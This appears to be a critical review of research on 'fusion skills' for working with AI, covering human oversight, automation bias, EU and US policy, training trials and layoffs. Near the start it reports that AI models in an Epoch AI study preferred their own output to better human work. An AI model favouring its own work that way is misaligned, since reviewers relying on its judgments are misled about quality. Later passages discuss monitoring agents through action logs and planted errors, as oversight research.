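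The results of recent comparisons between people and AI vary greatly by task. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI reported that its diagnostic system was right on 83 percent of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36 percent for generalist physicians using reference materials. The study did not test physicians overseeing the AI, so it doesn't show whether their review would have raised or lowered its accuracy, but the gap is a reason to worry about physicians who overrule the system freely. By contrast, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI found that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its employees on any task drawn from its own work, so a reviewer there would have plenty to fix. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason not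 to leave the reviewing to them.

### What accuracy leaves out

A defender of judgment integration could reply that people bring context, ethical judgment and accountability, and that tests with answer keys capture little of this. The point about context is strong. An employee who knows about the promised refund can improve on a model that is better at everything else, but the consultants could paste all their material into GPT-4, and none of them had private knowledge of the company, which was fictional. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly criticizes controlled studies of oversight for mostly using artificial checking tasks.

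That is an argument for asking people about what they know rather than having them approve everything. Having a human decide also doesn't guarantee an ethical decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which people made decisions about pretrial cases with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them.

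Accountability is valuable even when it doesn't improve accuracy, because a customer or patient may need someone to explain a decision and correct it. But a reviewer who has no realistic chance of finding the errors is mostly there to take the blame. Wilson and Daugherty also include accuracy among their measures of the skill, so its defenders can't entirely ignore the accuracy studies.

### Overseeing agents

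These difficulties grow when AI agents carry out whole processes. In their January 2026 article, Sharma and colleagues argue that companies will still need employees as "process stewards" because AI cannot capture all their unwritten knowledge, such as BMW workers' sense of how a BMW should look. They do not explain what the stewards would inspect. Stewards could not check every touchpoint, because according to the article a single accounts payable process in healthcare can have millions, more than any manager could comprehend.

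A steward could inspect a sample of finished cases and the log of which records the agents opened, what they changed, which payments they sent and who approved them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that later review needs a record of actions, and that live monitoring needs a signal that separates a bad action from an unusual one. A model's written reasoning may not show what drove its answer, so it can't replace such a log. The steward could also plant known errors and count how many the checks catch, much as Dong and colleagues did, which would at least provide numbers for the reviewer calculation.

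Current practice seems to fall well short of this. In a June 2026 video that Shimabukuro transcribed, Thomas Davenport, who studies and advises companies, said that he had long favored keeping people in the loop but was starting to doubt that it would work. He said that agents move much faster than people, and that human review is often "very cursory" because the software keeps prompting people for quick approvals. In the same video, Monica Caldas described starting with people at every other step of an agent-run process and later keeping them only "at the right places". The later design is probably better, provided the company knows where people are needed.

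Wilson and Daugherty ask workers to sense when to step in. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses part of the same problem by requiring providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand a system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop the system. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text.

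These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to high-risk AI covered by the product laws in Annex I. Most of Wilson and Daugherty's examples, such as planning a fitnesswear campaign, would probably fall outside both groups.

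Even where it applies, Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch. An employer could also give staff an override button but judge them by how many cases they clear per hour. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore goes further and recommends that overseers practice on cases known to be wrong, see the system's confidence and limits when they decide, and be able to overrule it without harming their careers.

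## Can training and public policy produce these skills?

Few employees get that sort of practice, or much AI training of any kind. Wilson and Daugherty surveyed 7,000 professionals in 2024. Of these, 94 percent said they were ready to learn new skills for working with generative AI, but only 5 percent said their employer was actively training its workforce in them on a significant scale. In early 2025, Close and colleagues found that 26 percent of workers had received training in collaborating with AI.

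The 5 and 26 percent figures are not directly comparable, because the 2024 question was about the employer's whole program and the 2025 question was about the worker's own experience. Someone who had attended a pilot workshop could truthfully report having had training, even at a company that trains hardly anyone. The samples also differ, since Close and colleagues surveyed 14,041 workers in 12 countries, not only professionals. The 94 percent figure deserves some caution too, because it is easy to say that one is ready to learn.

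Accenture described much the same gap before ChatGPT existed. In the 2018 paper by Accenture and the Aspen Institute, over two-thirds of workers recognized the importance of learning to work with intelligent machines, but only 3 percent of companies planned to increase their training spending significantly. Workers cited lack of time most often as a barrier (48 percent). Accenture sells the training that its surveys find missing, so an outside source is useful. *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace and the Value of Access* (2026), a post on the New York Federal Reserve's Liberty Street Economics blog, draws on a representative US survey from November 2025. A sizable share of workers considered AI training important, and a significant share of employers did not yet provide it. The gap is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain.

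Wilson and Daugherty advise workers not to wait, but to take online courses, experiment with prompting techniques, and press employers for more instruction and more chances to use language models. They name Coursera, three American universities and Accenture's own Udacity as course providers. This is reasonable advice for workers with spare time, but it gives them no way to find out whether a course has worked.

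### What a program would teach, and how to test it

The 2018 paper offers its ten "intelligences" as a guide for directing training and forming teams. They are physical, strategic, practical, analytical, creative, interpersonal, intrapersonal and moral intelligence, plus a growth mindset (the belief that effort can change one's abilities) and extended cognition (using tools as if they were part of one's own thinking). Several come from Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences, but many psychologists doubt that the intelligences in his theory are separate abilities. The paper also lists the aptitudes behind each fusion skill, but a trainer would struggle to build a course from words like "curiosity" and "trustworthy".

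*From AI fatigue to AI fluency*, a Chief Learning Officer article for corporate training managers, proposes making the three fusion skills of 2024 named learning outcomes that a company can assess. Employees would practice the skills on real tasks, with coaching, peer critiques of AI output, protected time to learn, prompt templates, and annotated examples. The article presents this as a cure for "AI fatigue", the exhaustion of workers who face constant new tools and unclear expectations. It neither tests whether the skills reduce fatigue nor explains how to assess them.

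Close and colleagues describe a biopharmaceutical company that trains its scientists in AI at three levels. Scientists learn the company's AI rules at the bronze level and prompting at the silver level, and those at the gold level can lead workshops for others. The order is sensible, but a gold-level scientist may still be bad at spotting a wrong answer.

An employer could test each skill on real work. The tests in the right-hand column are suggestions, not established instruments.

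| Skill | Aptitudes in the 2018 paper | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent interrogation | Business sense, curiosity, strategy, imagination | Give trained and untrained staff the same model and task, run each prompt several times, and have graders score the results without knowing who wrote the prompt |
| Judgment integration | Analysis, perception, intuition, ethics | Mix sound AI outputs with others that contain errors or lack context, then count the errors caught and the correct answers spoiled |
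| Reciprocal apprenticing | Practicality, inspiring others, trustworthiness, ethics | See whether the material a person saves for the AI improves its work on new tasks, and whether the person has become better at the job, with and without the AI |

Wilson and Daugherty's article, the 2018 paper and the Chief Learning Officer article all lack a validated test of fusion skills, meaning one shown to predict how well people work with AI. Without such a test, a company is likely to rely on attendance, certificates or people's own estimates of how much they have learned.

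Asking people to rate their own skills is the easiest way to measure whether training works, and probably the least useful. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people who completed an interactive tutorial, playing the part of a language model, rated their AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 for 133 people in a control group. They may well have learned something, but a higher self-rating doesn't show that they can catch an error in a sales forecast.

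Job advertisements are no substitute either. Bradlow, Crowley and colleagues (2026), in *The Skills Mismatch Economy*, present an index from the Wharton School and Accenture that compares the skills in more than 150 million American workers' profiles with those in more than 100 million job postings. The index measures what people claim and what employers request, not what anyone can do. Even so, it raises a problem for the 2018 paper, which urged companies to develop broad human abilities. Leadership, communication and problem solving turned out to be among the skills in greatest surplus, because workers listed them far more often than employers asked for them. (Claiming to be a good communicator is easy, so good communicators may still be scarce.)

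Bradlow and colleagues also found that the same skill can go with higher pay in one job and lower pay in another. Strategic analysis was associated with salaries more than $10,000 lower for validation leads but nearly $8,000 higher for sales representatives. These are correlations, but they are a reason to doubt that a general certificate in fusion skills would have similar value for everyone.

### Trials of training

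The best evidence would come from a trial that randomly assigns some people to training and compares their work with that of people who had none. Recent experiments come close, but each leaves out something important.

In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) studied 179 students, mostly engineering undergraduates, at Texas A&M University. The students spent three days teaching themselves how language models work. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the other could use anything except a language model. The ChatGPT group averaged 56 percent on the final exam, and the other group averaged 48 percent. These averages leave out the students who quit, 9 from the ChatGPT group and 20 from the other.

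Students' "AI Interaction Competence" predicted who benefited most from ChatGPT, while their grades and prior knowledge did not. This competence is the ability to write precise prompts, check the output and improve it over several rounds. It is close to intelligent interrogation and judgment integration combined, so the result appears to support Wilson and Daugherty. But Anand and Idan describe its measurement inconsistently. They list it among the things students assessed about themselves, and later write that they inferred it from behavior and did not ask students to assess it. If the scores were self-ratings, they may partly reflect confidence or experience.

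Anand and Idan recommend that companies offer short training in this competence, but they did not give any group such training. Instead, they gave some novices a roadmap of what to study and in what order. Those novices scored 45 percent, compared with 38 percent for novices who used ChatGPT without it, and the roadmap seemed to help most where competence was low. The evidence is weak (both results had p-values between 0.05 and 0.10), but it suggests laying out the task well can partly make up for a lack of skill with AI. Requiring an extra hour of study a day made no difference.

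Requiring people to follow a set procedure with AI can also make their work worse. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc. The researchers work for Microsoft, which makes Copilot, the AI tool the employees used. In the first task, pairs of employees wrote a plan for adopting AI. Half the pairs had to meet by video, talk the plan through and have Copilot write a draft from the transcript. They averaged 10.7 out of 22, while pairs who worked however they liked averaged 15.6. Of the 97 pairs given the procedure, 26 produced no document, compared with 4 of the 97 other pairs.

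Part of the problem was that many pairs never managed to meet. The group with the procedure also worked in the afternoon, while the other group worked in the morning, so tiredness may explain some of the gap. Farach and colleagues calculate that tiredness would have to be about three times as damaging as in earlier research to explain all of it. A company that wants to make a fusion skill a mandatory procedure should probably try it with a few teams first.

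The second task tested training more directly. The employees who had worked without the procedure learned Copilot's features and basic prompting. The others learned to treat it as a "thought partner", giving it context and feedback over several rounds, an approach similar to reciprocal apprenticing. Each person then wrote a response to concerns about AI's effects on privacy, jobs and energy use. The "thought partner" group averaged 18.1 out of 20 and the other group 17.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.223).

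The language model that graded the documents gave 68 percent of them full marks, which left little room for the test to show a benefit. Human graders, who scored a sample, gave 11.8 on average. Farach and colleagues therefore also compared the share of perfect scores, which was 77 percent with the "thought partner" training and 62 percent with the basic training. That is encouraging, but they chose the comparison after seeing the scores, and more than half of the "thought partner" group never submitted a document. Since everyone had some training, the experiment can't show whether either kind is better than none.

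Trials with physicians bear more directly on judgment integration. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered prompting and how to evaluate a model's output critically. They then diagnosed six fictitious patients and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

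Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3 percent, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Only half the cases in the flawed set contained errors, so the loss on those cases was presumably about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70 percent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, and the errors are unlikely to have misled the rest.

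Physicians still showed automation bias after 20 hours of training that included directly relevant practice. The study cannot show whether the training helped, because the researchers randomized the errors but not the training. Untrained physicians might have done much worse or the same.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* has the same gap because its trial, also in Pakistan, included no untrained physicians. Trained physicians scored 71.4 percent with a language model and 42.6 percent with conventional resources. The paper concludes that AI education is critically needed, but the benefit may have come entirely from the model. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, which suggests that they had not learned when to accept its answer.

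A better trial would not be hard to run. Few companies can train everyone at once, so they could randomly choose who goes first and use the people still waiting as the comparison group. Both groups would review a mix of sound and flawed AI outputs from their own field, after the course and again a few months later. Accenture, with about 791,000 employees in 2025, could do this more easily than almost any other company.

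### When successful companies describe themselves

In a survey published by Accenture, Close and colleagues report that the 11 percent of organizations most ready for "co-learning" had five times higher workforce engagement, four times faster skill development and eight times more trust in leadership than others. They scored readiness from 39 questions in the same survey that supplied much of the information about skills and trust, and an employee who likes the company will probably rate it highly on all three. Financial data show that revenue at these organizations also grew 2.8 percentage points faster than at their peers. But a company that is growing quickly can afford more training, so even this does not show whether the readiness or the growth came first.

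The 2018 paper's example of Discover Financial has similar problems. The company paid for employees to go back to school and calculated a return of 144 percent. Employees in the program got larger raises and more promotions than those outside it, but people who sign up for a degree while working are likely to be unusually ambitious, and some would have been promoted anyway.

A more promising example in the paper is a 12-month factory program that taught communication, problem solving, decision-making and stress management. An MIT Sloan evaluation found that the program returned roughly 250 percent within eight months of ending, mostly through higher productivity and faster work on complex tasks. This is a good reason to think companies underrate such training, though the program had nothing to do with AI.

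### Who should pay?

Wilson and Daugherty's 2024 article calls for organizations to invest and for individuals to show initiative, study and work hard, but it proposes no public policy. Their donation of their book royalties to retraining is generous, but it is private charity. The 2018 paper, which Daugherty co-wrote, goes further and gives "Lifelong Learning and Training Accounts" as an example of how to share the cost. The Aspen Institute's Future of Work Initiative had proposed these accounts for the United States. Workers, employers and the government would all pay into a tax-advantaged account, and the worker could spend the money on education or training at any point in a career.

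Such an account would help workers whose employers offer no training, and they could presumably keep it when they change jobs. It would not solve the most common problem in the same paper's survey, which was lack of time. A warehouse worker with $2,000 to spend but no free afternoons may never use it. Workers would also have to choose a course despite very little evidence about which ones work.

The paper's other example is SkillsFuture, Singapore's national program of study subsidies and training credits for people at every stage of life. According to the paper, a separate government task force helps laid-off workers, and seven in ten of those it helped in 2017 found work within six months. We cannot tell how much the task force contributed without knowing how many similar people found work on their own.

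More recent public measures concern AI literacy, roughly the knowledge and skills to use AI sensibly and recognize its risks. Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect in February 2025, originally required companies that provide or use AI systems to do their best to ensure that the staff who work with these systems are sufficiently AI-literate. The companies also had to consider the people on whom the systems would be used, a requirement that overlaps slightly with responsible normalizing. The article set no curriculum, minimum hours or test. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the companies' duty with one for itself and national governments to encourage such training.

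The US Department of Labor has relied on guidance and existing funds. In August 2025 it encouraged states to use federal workforce money for AI literacy, and in February 2026 it published a voluntary framework for training programs. Two of the framework's five subjects, directing AI effectively and evaluating its output, are close to intelligent interrogation and judgment integration. The department didn't necessarily get them from Wilson and Daugherty, since anyone who listed what people do with a language model would probably include both.

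The European approach puts the duty on employers, who control working hours and choose the tools, so its original form dealt better with the shortage of time. The American framework is more specific about what to teach. Neither requires evidence that trained workers catch more errors, and after the physician trial, that evidence seems the most important thing to require.

### When the job disappears

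Skills policy can also shift responsibility onto workers. If a company automates a department and then offers its staff a prompting course, those who lose their jobs may seem to have failed to adapt, even though no course could help them work with AI in jobs that no longer exist. Wilson and Daugherty come close to shifting responsibility in this way when they tell readers that many of them will "need to take matters into" their own hands.

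Wilson and Daugherty argue that most jobs will change, not vanish. The 2018 paper predicts that robots "by and large, will not be taking our jobs". It describes how PlainsCapital Bank in Texas combined the work of tellers, advisers and customer service agents into a new role and trained internal candidates for it. Accenture's page for the book is more cautious and acknowledges that AI will disrupt certain professions and that many people will need education, training and support to prepare for new or transformed jobs.

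The 2018 paper also describes a midsized bank that closed almost half its branches as customers moved online. The bank dismissed 90 percent of the affected staff, retrained the other 10 percent for call centers and hired new people for its online business. The paper criticizes the bank because morale fell among the remaining workers. This argument appeals to the bank's own interests, so it would be less likely to persuade a company that expected to need few of its remaining workers.

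Accenture has faced the same choice. By 2018 it had used its own learning platform to retrain more than 165,000 people in newer technologies. In September 2025 Julie Sweet told investors that the company had trained more than 550,000 employees in the basics of generative AI. She also said it was quickly letting people go where it had concluded that retraining was not a viable way to get the skills it needed.

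Accenture may have been right about those employees, and retraining remained its main strategy. But few companies have more experience of retraining or more reason to believe in it, and Accenture still decided that it would not work for everyone. People for whom retraining doesn't work need income while they look for work and help finding a job that uses the skills they already have, and a course in fusion skills doesn't provide either.
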